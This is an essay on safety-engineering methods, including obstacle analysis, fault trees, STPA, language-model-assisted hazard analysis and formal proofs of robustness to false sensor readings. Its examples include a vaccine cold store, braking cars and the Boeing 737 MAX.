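To find obstacles, the designer negates the goal, then uses known facts to replace the result with something more specific. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call this step *regression*. For the cold store, the negated requirement is that the vaccine at some time goes above 8 °C or below 2 °C. The designer knows that the controller holds the reading at 5 °C, and that the reading is the true temperature plus a bias b. The vaccine therefore settles at 5 − b, and

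- 5 − b > 8 when b < −3
- 5 − b < 2 when b > 3.

Under sensor assumption E, the error is at most 0.5 °C. The requirement needs much less accuracy, since it still holds with a constant error of up to 3 °C in either direction.

However, this margin shrinks because the controller can't hold the temperature perfectly steady and some boxes may be warmer than the probe. The table repeats the calculation with the figures from the earlier examples.

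| What the calculation includes | Reading may be too low by | Reading may be too high by |
|---|---|---|
| A constant temperature of 5 − b everywhere | 3 °C | 3 °C |
| Swings of 1 °C around the average | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| The same swings, and boxes by an open door 1.5 °C warmer than the probe | 0.5 °C | 2 °C |

In the last row, the design needs exactly the original tolerance of 0.5 °C, but only for readings that are too low. The calculation also shows that a slightly low thermometer combined with an unnoticed open door is dangerous, which an analyst who considers one fault at a time would miss.

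Once the designer has a limit on b, they can work out a limit for each of its causes. With a tolerance of 2 °C, a corroded plug becomes dangerous when it adds about 0.8 ohms to the circuit of a platinum sensor, and moisture does when the resistance of the leakage path falls below about 13,000 ohms. A technician can measure both resistances. Drift of 0.1 °C a week takes 20 weeks to reach 2 °C, so a monthly comparison with a reference thermometer would catch it in time.

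Van Lamsweerde and Letier also give a procedure for finding missing obstacles. The designer checks whether the goal could fail even if none of the listed obstacles occurred. In the cold store, it could fail if the reading sticks at 4 °C or the cooler breaks down. In either case the controller can't hold the reading at 5 °C, so the calculation above doesn't apply. "The controller holds the reading at 5 °C" is therefore another goal with its own obstacles.

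For designers who don't want to use formal logic, van Lamsweerde and Letier offer prompts similar to guide words. The information a controller needs about an object's state may be unavailable, late or wrong. Wrong information may be corrupted or out of date, or the controller may confuse it with something else, such as a value in another unit. The controller may also confuse two objects of the same kind. Suppose an installer swaps the thermometer cables of two neighbouring cold stores. When store A is slightly too warm, its reading makes the cooler in store B run. Store B gets colder, and its low reading keeps the cooler in store A off. Store B freezes while store A warms up, although both thermometers are accurate.

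### Choosing what to do about an obstacle

Some ways of dealing with an obstacle prevent it, others make it rarer, and others limit the damage. The table applies van Lamsweerde and Letier's main strategies to a thermometer that reads too low.

| Strategy | What it could mean for the cold store |
|---|---|
| Choose another way to meet the higher goal | Stock a vaccine that keeps at room temperature |
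| Give the task to someone or something else | Have a nurse check a separate thermometer and set the cooler |
| Prevent the obstacle | Seal the connector against moisture |
| Weaken the goal | Promise 2 to 8 °C only while the door is shut |
| Change the surroundings | Move the boxes away from the door |
| Make the obstacle rarer | Replace the probe every year |
| Restore the goal afterwards | Correct the reading when the monthly check finds an error |
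| Limit the consequences | Put a heat-sensitive label on every vial |
| Do nothing | Accept errors too small to do harm |

Vaccine is kept cold so that no patient receives a spoiled dose, and a heat-sensitive label helps protect that goal when the cooling fails. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give the example of a mine where pumps control the water level. If the water rises too fast for the pumps, an alarm that gets the miners out still prevents anyone from drowning. A thermometer that reads too high can lead to the vaccine being frozen, which a heat-sensitive label would not reveal, so this fault needs a different safeguard.

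They tried the method on London's computerised ambulance dispatch system, which failed twice in October and November 1992. From the official inquiry report they reconstructed the system's goals, worked out what could obstruct them, and compared these obstacles with what had gone wrong. One obstacle was that a crew at a station might take a different ambulance from the one the computer had assigned, making the computer's record false. Many of the reported failures came from handling this obstacle badly.

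The designers could have had crews report the change, or blocked an ambulance from leaving without an order. They could also have removed the incident's location from the printed order and shown it only on the assigned ambulance's own terminal. Van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that this last option would be risky if the terminals often broke down. Resolving one obstacle can thus create another, so the designer has to analyse the changed system again.

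The obstacles they derived covered the problems that occurred in the two failures, along with many that could have occurred but didn't. This is weaker evidence than a prediction, because they already had the inquiry report when they did the analysis.

### Fault trees and the assumption of independence

If a designer keeps breaking an obstacle down into causes, the result is a *fault tree*. The harm is at the top, and each event below it is connected by OR, if any one of the causes is enough, or by AND, if the harm needs all of them. Suppose the top event is that some boxes exceed 8 °C during the night without an alarm. Using the limits in the first table, the designer might list these causes:

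- A: the thermometer reads more than 2 °C low.
- B: someone leaves the door open all night.
- C: the camera's software reports the door as closed.
- D: the thermometer reads between 0.5 and 2 °C low.

The tree is then

harm = A or (B and C and D).

The smallest combinations of events that can cause the harm are called *minimal cut sets*. Here they are {A} and {B, C, D}. The combination {A, B} would also spoil the vaccine, but it isn't minimal because A alone is enough. A cut set with one member deserves attention first, because no other safeguard can prevent the harm once that event occurs.

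A fault tree can also give a probability. If the events joined by AND are independent, the designer multiplies their probabilities. Suppose A has a probability of 1 in 10,000 on any night. The table gives invented figures for the other events, first as if they were independent, then allowing for the humid air that an open door lets in. This air mists the lens and can get into the thermometer's wiring.

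| Event | Probability if independent | Probability given the events above it |
|---|---|---|
| B: door open all night | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| C: software reports "closed" | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 |
| D: thermometer 0.5 to 2 °C low | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |
| All three | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A and D can't occur together, so the designer can add the probabilities of the two cut sets. If the events are treated as independent, the total is 0.00011 per night, or about one spoiled night in 25 years. With the humid air included, it is 0.0011, or about one in two and a half years. In the independent calculation, the badly wrong thermometer causes 91% of the risk, so the designer would spend money on a better one. When the humid air is included, 91% comes from the combination that begins with the open door, so a spring that closes the door would do more good.

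Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a prediction that went wrong. The manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. A fleet of 50 aircraft flying around the clock would accumulate only 16,800 hours in that time. If the manufacturer's figure were right and the failures independent, the chance of two or more failures in those hours would be about one in 700,000.

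The same aircraft had a system to remove smoke, but the battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered it, so its valves could not move. A designer might have expected smoke to reach the cabin only if the battery and this system both failed, and joined the two failures with an AND gate in the tree, but needing both failures gives little protection if the first causes the second.

### Control loops and accidents in which no part failed

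A fault tree can include design errors, but analysts usually fill it in with component failures. Leveson and Thomas argue that many accidents in systems with software happen when parts that all work as their designers intended interact dangerously. Analysts using their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), therefore look for unsafe commands before they look for faults.

The analyst first defines the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each dangerous case is an *unsafe control action*. Finally, the analyst works back to explain why the controller might behave that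 way.

The cold store has one loop in which the software runs the cooler and the thermometer reports the result. The table gives an example of each type of unsafe command in this loop.

| The command to run the cooler | Unsafe control action | Feedback that could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The cooler stays off while the vaccine is above 8 °C | The reading is stuck at 4 °C |
| Given | The cooler runs while the vaccine is at 2 °C | A broken platinum wire registers as extreme heat |
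| Given too late | The cooler starts three hours after the vaccine passes 5 °C | A full buffer delays the readings |
| Stopped too soon | The cooler stops while newly delivered boxes are at 12 °C | The probe measures the air, which cools faster than the boxes |

Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts describe an unsafe control action in terms of the true state of the world, as in "The cooler stays off while the vaccine is above 8 °C". Writing "The cooler stays off because the software has recorded a low temperature" confuses the danger with one of its causes, and the analyst may then overlook the other causes.

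The controller's *process model* is its record of the state of the world, and many scenarios start with an error in it. The handbook lists several causes. A sensor's signal may not arrive, or the sensor may respond badly. The controller may misinterpret a correct signal. The system may also have no sensor for the quantity, as with the warm boxes in the table. To cover attacks, the analyst also asks how someone could inject, alter or block the signal.

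The handbook's main example is an aircraft's automatic brakes. While the anti-skid system works to prevent a wheel from locking, the wheel speed can briefly drop to zero, and the sensor correctly reports this. If the software takes the reading to mean that the aircraft has stopped, it won't apply the brakes, and the aircraft may run off the runway.

The Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way, which *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces through the control loop. The spacecraft's legs vibrated as they unfolded, and their sensors signalled a touchdown. The software recorded that the spacecraft was on the ground and switched off its engines, and the lander crashed. According to the handbook, it was still 40 metres up when the engines stopped. The false signals were expected during unfolding, but the software requirements didn't mention them, possibly because the software was not supposed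 to be running at that stage. Its engineers had started it early to spread the processor's workload.

In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches detecting weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers therefore stayed shut. The pilots expected them to open as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner, but this pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

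A less serious case happened on the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with anti-theft devices that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferry's movement set off the devices, and the cars were stuck on board until tow trucks arrived. The devices had correctly detected movement, but their designer had assumed that only a thief would cause it.

The cold store could fail in this way during a long delivery. Suppose the software sounds the alarm after the door has been open for five minutes. The staff open it for four minutes, shut it for one, and repeat this for two hours. The camera reports every change correctly, and the timer restarts each time the door closes. The cooler runs constantly but can't keep up. The thermometer shows the temperature rising, but the software uses the reading only to control the cooler, so no alarm sounds. An FMEA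 of the thermometer, camera and cooler would not find this problem, because none of them has failed. An analyst who asks when a missing alarm would be dangerous has a good chance of finding it.

### Whether STPA finds more than the older methods

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has been compared many times with fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and similar methods, and that it always found every scenario the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. In some cases the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that this is to be expected because the older methods rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete.

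Kim's *STPA to Subsea* summarises two of the comparisons. Japan's space agency tried STPA on an uncrewed spacecraft and found everything that was already in the fault tree, as well as design flaws, software errors and dangerous interactions. The US missile defence system had already been through standard hazard analyses when two people spent three months on an STPA. They found so many flaws that the government delayed deployment by six months to fix them.

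The missile defence case is good evidence that the earlier analyses had missed important problems. It is weaker evidence that STPA was the reason they were found, because a new team with three more months might have found some of them by any method. Kim's summary gives no counts for either system, and Leveson and Thomas, who developed and promote the method, cite workshop presentations for their general claim. A fairer test would give teams using different methods the same system and the same number of hours, then have engineers judge whether each scenario is real without knowing which method produced it.

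A longer list of scenarios is not necessarily better. An analyst can split "the reading is too low" into ten scenarios, each with its own cause, and gain nothing if the same safeguard deals with all ten.

### Whether a list can ever be complete

One objection to all these methods is that they can only find what somebody thinks of. Nobody can prove that a list contains every way a sensor could mislead a system.

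Van Lamsweerde and Letier reply that a designer can prove completeness relative to what the designer knows. Their example is the same kind of runway accident as Kang's, in which software took turning wheels as the sign that an aircraft had landed. The assumption is that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft moves along the runway. The designer knows that the wheels turn only if they are out, they are not blocked, and the aircraft is not sliding on a film of water. The failure of any of these conditions is an obstacle.

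To prove that the list of obstacles is complete, the designer needs the premise that wheels always turn when all three conditions hold. Without it, the proof fails and the designer has to look for a fourth obstacle. If an aircraft can land so softly that its wheels barely touch the runway, the premise is false and the proof does not show that the list is complete. The proof is still useful because it reduces the doubtful claim to a single sentence that a pilot or a tyre engineer can dispute.

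Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this claim covers only the types. The analyst still has to work out when each command would be dangerous and why a controller might give it. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for these reasons too, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Reviewers can notice an empty space in a table more easily than a missing paragraph in a report, but they can't notice a control loop that is missing from the diagram.

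The best reply, in my cold-store terms, is that the designer doesn't always need the causes.

A monthly comparison with a reference thermometer reveals a steady error of 2 °C whether it comes from moisture, ageing or a cause that no engineer has yet described. Van Lamsweerde and Letier similarly stopped their analysis of the ambulance system at the obstacle that the vehicle-tracking system reports a wrong position, because the designer can deal with that without knowing why it happens. Periodic checks can still miss errors that come and go between them, and they don't help with a quantity that nobody thought to check.

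### Hazard analysis by language models

These analyses are slow and repetitive, so engineers have tried giving them to large language models. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) reports that some firms claim AI can cut the effort of safety certification by 60 to 80%. It also cites a study by Diemert and Weber, in which 64% of a model's hazard-analysis responses contained useful information.

Early results depended heavily on how people used the language models. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake and to a system that manages electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT was unreliable without human intervention, but might outperform human experts in a carefully designed process. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, used ChatGPT and Gemini without human help and found both weak. The models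 did not consider the system as a whole and failed to build on their own earlier answers, which is a serious fault in STPA because each step depends on the one before.

A model's output can resemble an expert's without being right. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of an industrial plant and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. Even if 37% of those were valid, an engineer would have to find and remove about 22 false ones. The safeguards the models suggested were mostly procedures for staff, with few changes to the equipment. The models included GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, so the percentages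 may not apply to current models. The gap between similarity and validity is still a reason to distrust any evaluation that measures only similarity.

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5. They collected 3,000 cases from real car projects, all involving unintended driving force, and used 1,000 for testing. The models had to describe the hazard and the people at risk, then rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be, and how easily people could avoid it. A table in the car industry's safety standard converts these ratings into a risk class. Class D requires the strictest safety measures and class A the mildest, while QM means ordinary quality management is enough.

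Most of the models scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. Their descriptions of how the situation leads to the accident matched the experts' much less well, with a best score of 0.2. They often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or the distance to the next car. In one published example, the experts' answer mentions a downhill road but the scenario as printed does not, so part of the low score may reflect information that the model never had.

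Wu and colleagues scored the risk class with macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights rare and common classes equally. A perfect score is 1, and the best model reached 0.261. A few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made them more likely to underrate hazards, which is a dangerous error. They assigned QM to 41.0% of the cases that the experts had put in classes A to C, compared with 14.9% without written reasoning. Models also overrated some hazards. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was slowing down from 40 km/h. At that speed, the driver would have about three seconds even without braking, and the experts chose class B. The model rated the situation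 as almost impossible to control, which led to class D.

Language models seem more useful for working through a fixed list of questions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes them as effective at checking each command for ways it could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or too short. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues tested models on STPA analyses built by engineers and researchers, and reported "a high degree of accuracy" on the automated tasks.

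In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) took this idea further by having ordinary software make the list. A language model first proposes the controllers and their commands. The software then creates a space for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each space or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip any.

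Five models were tested on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. The number of unsafe control actions still ranged from an average of 45 per system with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Such differences are possible partly because the program can only create spaces for the commands a model has proposed. If the model leaves out the cold store's door alarm, the program creates no spaces for it, and the finished table has no visible gap. The counts don't show how many of the 183 entries were valid or how many real dangers the shorter lists missed.

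In one run, eight of a model's answers stopped partway through, and the program recorded them as "not applicable". The log records this, but someone who reads only the table could think the model had judged that there was no danger. Software that replaces a missing temperature reading with 0 creates the same problem.

An engineer who receives a long, fluent list may also check the entries and forget to look for what is missing. *The Competence Shadow* cites research that links such over-reliance on automation to poor performance by teams of people and AI. Engineers can guard against this by drawing the control loops and writing their own list before they see the model's. They can then compare the lists to see what each one missed and to estimate roughly how much both missed. Suppose the engineers find 40 real hazards, the model finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. If the two searches were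 independent, finding 24 of the engineers' 40 would suggest that the model finds 60% of all hazards, so the total would be about 30 / 0.6 = 50. The two lists together contain 46, which leaves about four undiscovered. The true number of undiscovered hazards is probably higher, because a model trained on engineers' writing is likely to overlook the same things as they do.

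## Removing the sensor assumption from a formal model

The cold store's limits on sensor error came from a few lines of arithmetic. For a car or an aircraft, engineers may need a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the software and its surroundings precise enough for a computer to check proofs about it. The sensor assumption is often easy to overlook in such models because a single symbol stands for both the true quantity and the reading.

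### Two variables for each quantity

Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, start by giving each measured quantity two variables. They use *hybrid programs*, which combine ordinary program steps with differential equations. Each cycle has a control step, in which the software reads its sensors and chooses an action, and a physical step, in which the world changes for a short time. In a typical model of a car, both steps use the same variable v for the speed. Xiang and colleagues replace it with v_p, the physical speed, and v_s, the sensed speed. At the start of each control step, the new model sets

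v_s := v_p

where := means "takes the value of". The car behaves exactly as before, but the sensor assumption is now a single line that a designer can delete. Xiang and colleagues replace this line with an instruction that lets v_s take any value at all, then ask what they can still prove about the physical variables.

In the cold store, the line would be r := x. Without that line, the reading could stay at 4 °C forever, so the cooler would never start and the designer could not prove any upper limit on the vaccine's temperature. If the designer adds the weaker condition |r − x| ≤ 0.5, the original proof works again.

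A model that lets the reading take any value covers bias, drift, a stuck sensor and replayed readings, whatever their causes, so the designer doesn't have to list them. It doesn't cover a missing reading, because v_s always holds some number.

### A car that brakes too late

The main example, which Xiang and colleagues take from a textbook by André Platzer, is a car approaching an obstacle. In each cycle of at most ε seconds, the software either accelerates at a rate A or brakes at a rate B. It may accelerate only if the car could still stop in time afterwards. During one cycle of acceleration, a car with speed v travels vε + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε. It then needs a further (v + Aε)²/2B to stop. The distance d to the obstacle must exceed the sum of the two, and multiplying by 2B gives the rule in the model:

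2Bd > v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε)

Suppose A is 2 m/s², B is 6 m/s² and ε is 0.1 seconds (the figures are invented). At 20 m/s, the right-hand side is 400 + 8 × 4.02 = 432.16. The left-hand side is 12d, so the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than about 36 metres away.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s but the sensor reads 15. The software calculates 225 + 8 × 3.02 = 249.16 and allows acceleration until the obstacle is about 21 metres away. At 25 metres the software still allows acceleration, but the car can no longer stop in time. Braking over 25 metres reduces v² by 2 × 6 × 25 = 300, from 400 to 100, so the car would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s even if it braked immediately.

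The table shows the effect of other errors at a true speed of 20 m/s. The impact speed is for a car that only just satisfies the rule, accelerates for one more cycle, and then brakes fully.

| Speed reading too low by | Car may accelerate beyond | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 36.0 m | No impact |
| 0.1 m/s | 35.7 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s | 34.3 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 32.6 m | 6.4 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 29.4 m | 8.9 m/s |
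| 5 m/s | 20.8 m | 13.5 m/s |

An error of half a percent causes a collision because the rule has no safety margin. The car also hits at a higher speed than one might expect, since a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

If the designer knows that the reading is never more than 1 m/s too low, the software can add 1 m/s to it before applying the rule. A correct reading of 20 m/s then counts as 21, and the threshold rises to about 39.6 metres, so the car brakes earlier than it needs to. If the true speed is 20 m/s but the sensor reads 19, the corrected speed is right. The designer can now prove that the car stops in time for any error up to 1 m/s, but a sensor that reads 5 m/s too low would still cause a crash.

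### Two kinds of robustness

Proving that a complete vehicle is safe may be too difficult even if its sensors are perfect. Xiang and colleagues therefore also study whether false readings can make a difference, and define two properties.

A system has *robust safety* against false readings from a given set of sensors if safety with faithful sensors implies safety when those sensors can report anything. The braking car doesn't have this property for its speed sensor.

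The other property is *robustness of high-integrity state*. The designer chooses the variables that a suspect sensor must not influence, such as the car's speed. The property holds if every run with false readings has a matching run with faithful readings, and vice versa. Two runs match if the chosen variables have the same values in both at the start and end of every cycle. For example, a false reading from the cabin thermometer may change the heating but not the speed. In the cold store, a false temperature reading can't affect the door alarm, because the alarm depends only on the camera.

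A false reading can change a system's behaviour without making it unsafe. If the speed sensor reads too high, the car brakes early. Its speed then differs from what it would have been with a correct reading, but it doesn't hit the obstacle.

Xiang and colleagues compare two runs by putting two copies of the system into one program. One copy has faithful sensors, while in the other the suspect sensor can report any value. They rename the second copy's variables, for example from v_p to v_p1. Both copies use the same driving choices, and their physical steps run in parallel for the same length of time. The designer then tries to prove that if the chosen variables have the same values in both copies at the start, they also do after every cycle. This is an ordinary statement about a single program, so KeYmaera X, an existing tool for proofs about hybrid programs, can check it.

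The method assumes that a false reading can't change how often the software runs or influence the choices that the two copies share. These assumptions are reasonable if a human driver decides when to brake. In a driverless car, software makes that decision, so the designer has to model how it decides. Otherwise, the proof would assume what it was supposed to show.

If false readings affect only a small part of the program, it is easier to show that this part gives the same output with or without them. The rest of the system then behaves the same too.

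### Anti-lock brakes and a shared bus

Xiang and colleagues applied these methods to three systems. One was an anti-lock brake, which releases a wheel when it is about to lock. The controller compares the wheel's speed with the car's, so a false wheel speed can make it brake at the wrong time. Earlier researchers had produced false wheel speeds with an electromagnet near the sensor.

Xiang and colleagues found that the brake was not robustly safe with one wheel-speed sensor. They proved that it was robustly safe with three sensors and a majority vote, provided that at most one sensor is false. Their voting rule uses the first reading if it equals either of the others, and otherwise uses the second.

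The voting rule works in the model because faithful sensors agree exactly. Suppose three real sensors read 50.1, 5.0 and 50.2, and the second is false. No two readings are equal, so the rule chooses 5.0. A designer who copied the rule into a real brake would lose the protection proved for the model. The vote has to count close readings as agreeing, and the proof has to account for the error this allows.

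The brake model also shows a loophole in the definition of robust safety. A system that is unsafe even with perfect sensors counts as robustly safe, because the definition only restricts systems that are safe with perfect sensors. The printed brake model starts the car at speed 100 with any wheel speed from zero upwards, but counts the car as safe above speed 25 only if the wheel speed is at least 1. A car that starts with a stationary wheel violates this condition, so the model is unsafe before anyone interferes with a sensor. Taken literally, the definition would make even the single-sensor brake robustly safe. The proof for three sensors is still informative, because it shows that the brake behaves the same with and without the false reading.

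Another case was a driverless car in which the speed control and the cabin heating share a communication line, or bus. The bus carries one message per cycle, labelled as either an acceleration or a heating command. Heating commands can use the bus only when the acceleration command has not changed. Using KeYmaera X, Xiang and colleagues proved that a false cabin temperature reading can't affect the car's position, speed or acceleration.

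The proof assumes that the labels are always right. In the model, a heating command is either 1 or −1. If a fault gave it the wrong label, the car would treat a command to heat the cabin as a command to accelerate at 1 m/s².

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The remaining case was the flight-control software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX 8 accidents. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia, killing all 157.

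*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software pushed the aircraft's nose down in manual flight if the wing flaps were retracted and the angle of attack was too high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

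On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Over about the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement, but not fully at the end. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's.

The readings were probably wrong for different reasons. Indonesia's final report concluded that a repair shop in Florida had most likely miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor (*Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, Anchorage Daily News, 2019). The NTSB believes the Ethiopian sensor lost its vane after hitting something, most likely a bird. A model in which the reading can take any value covers both causes.

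The aircraft's flight dynamics are too complicated for current methods to prove it safe, so Xiang and colleagues left them unspecified and modelled only how the readings reach MCAS. In the original design, a single false reading can reach MCAS unchecked. In their version of Boeing's repair, the software compares the two sensors' readings and replaces the angle with 0 if they differ, so MCAS stays off. They report a proof that this design is robustly safe against an attack on either sensor.

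The repair works only if the other sensor is right, since two sensors with the same false reading would pass the comparison. The printed model does not fully ensure this, because it lets one sensor take any value even before the attack, and the attack can then let the other take any value too. If at most one sensor is wrong, MCAS receives either the true angle or 0.

The aircraft must also be safe when MCAS is off, but the model can't be used to check this because it omits the flight dynamics. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) concludes from analysis, simulation and flight tests that the aircraft can continue to fly and land safely without MCAS.

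The approved software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the sensor readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time. It does not require exact agreement, which real sensors would almost never reach. A sensor that reads 5 degrees too high can therefore pass the check, and the proof for exact agreement does not cover this case. To limit the possible harm, the software also allows MCAS to activate only once for each high reading and prevents it from moving the tail so far that the pilots can't control the aircraft with the control column alone.

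### Which deviations a design tolerates

A designer who knows that a system depends on a sensor assumption can ask which violations of it the system would tolerate. Kang writes the changed environment as E′ = E + Δ, where E is the expected environment and Δ is the deviation, and looks for every Δ under which the requirement still holds. Kang, Zhang and colleagues developed a tool that finds these deviations automatically, representing each one as a sequence of events that would not occur in the expected environment. They applied it to safety-critical user interfaces and network protocols. The tool works only for models that move between separate states, such as "open" and "closed".

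A simplified version of the cold store's door alarm is small enough to analyse by hand. Suppose the camera's software reports "open" or "closed" once a minute. After someone leaves the door open, the alarm must sound within ten reports. The software sounds the alarm after five "open" reports in a row.

If the camera reports correctly, all ten reports are "open". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of ten reports, so the other 1,023 are deviations. The alarm still sounds in time in 111 of them. These include every sequence with a single false "closed", because at least five correct reports in a row always come before or after it. There are 45 ways for two reports to be false, and the alarm sounds in time in 30 of them. It does not sound in time if, for example, the fourth and eighth reports are false.

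Suppose the designer changes the rule so that the alarm sounds if any five of the last ten reports are "open". The system then tolerates up to five false reports in any position, or 637 deviations. The new rule would also catch staff who keep restarting the original alarm's timer by briefly shutting the door, but the alarm would sound more often on busy days.

The number of tolerated deviations is a poor measure of risk, because some deviations are far more likely than others. If the camera freezes on a picture of the closed door, all ten reports are false. This is one of the 1,023 deviations, but it may well be the most common, and neither design tolerates it.

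For continuous quantities, such as speed, a designer can limit the size of the error instead. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024) applies this idea to hybrid programs and replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number. *Forward robustness* compares the system's degree of safety with and without the false readings. In one example, the two values are 3.7 and 4, so the forward robustness is 3.7/4 = 0.925. *Backward robustness* measures how well the system's permitted starting states withstand an attempt to drive it into an unsafe state. Both measures apply only to systems that are safe without the attack, so they avoid the loophole in the earlier definition.

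The timing of a false reading can matter as much as its size. In *A Formal Approach to Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2016), Lanotte, Merro and colleagues group attacks by which devices they can affect and when. A system tolerates an attack if the attack causes no observable behaviour that couldn't occur without it. They proved that a system that tolerates the most powerful attack in a group also tolerates every other attack in that group, so the designer needs to check only the most powerful one.

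Their example is an engine that becomes unsafe only after its temperature has been above 9.9 degrees for five time steps in a row. A brief false reading might do no harm, but a longer one could keep the cooling off until the engine is damaged. A later paper, *Towards a formal notion of impact metric for cyber-physical attacks* (Lanotte, Merro and Tini, 2018), also calculates when an attack's effects first become visible and when they peak. The time between the two indicates how long operators have to respond.

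### Searching simulations for a damaging false reading

These proofs require equations or rules that describe the whole system, which are hard to obtain when a neural network interprets the sensor data. An engineer can instead run the system in a simulator and replace some of the readings with false ones, a method called *fault injection*. Waiting for dangerous combinations to occur on the road would take too long. Xiang and colleagues cite an estimate that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability through testing alone.

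There are too many possible false readings to try them all, even in a simulator. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) defines *falsification* as an efficient search for a case in which the system violates its requirement. A search program can score each simulated run by how close the car came to the obstacle, then try small changes to the most dangerous runs.

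The braking car is simple enough that we can calculate what such a search would find. Suppose the car starts from rest and accelerates until the rule tells it to brake, and the speed sensor reads 0 for one 0.1-second cycle. A false reading during the first 101 cycles has no effect, because the car would be accelerating anyway. The worst moment for a false reading is the cycle in which the car should start to brake, when it is travelling at 20.2 m/s and the obstacle is 34 metres away. The car then accelerates for one more cycle before braking, and hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s.

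Braking takes about 34 cycles, so a false reading at a random moment has about a one in four chance of causing a collision, even in this worst case with no spare distance. With the allowance of 1 m/s, the car brakes earlier, so after one false reading it still stops with about 0.8 metres to spare. If the sensor reads 0 for two cycles in a row, the car can still hit the obstacle, at about 4.8 m/s. The designer could have the software reject a drop from 20 m/s to 0 within a tenth of a second, which is physically impossible.

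An engineer should inject the fault at the sensor, because one false reading can have several effects. Before the 737 MAX accidents, Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. According to the NTSB, Boeing produced the nose-down movement directly and did not simulate a false angle of attack. The pilots therefore did not experience its other effects. On the accident flights, the false angle also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots on these flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A simulator test with a false sensor reading would have reproduced the combined warnings they faced.

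After a simulated crash, the engineer needs to know which injected faults contributed to it. Elimelech and colleagues look for a smallest set of conditions that is enough to reproduce the same failure. In their experiments, they removed obstacles from a simulated track to find which ones had caused a driverless car to crash. An engineer could do the same with false readings. Checking every set is practical only for small problems, since 20 false readings form more than a million sets. They therefore also developed a faster search that estimates how much each condition contributed, although it doesn't always find the best explanation.

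### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies only to the model. The braking car's model assumes that the brakes always slow the car at 6 m/s². On a wet road they might slow it at only 4 m/s². If the car accelerates for the last time at 36 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 11.7 m/s, even with a perfect speed sensor. Deleting v_s := v_p would not reveal this problem, because the false assumption is about the brakes.

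Separate variables for the true quantity and the sensor reading also do not help if the designer has chosen the wrong physical quantity. Suppose that x, in a model of the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, is the temperature of the air around the thermometer. Warming that air then does not make the reading false. The designer would need a third variable for the temperature of the air over the airport, and would have to state how the other two relate to it.

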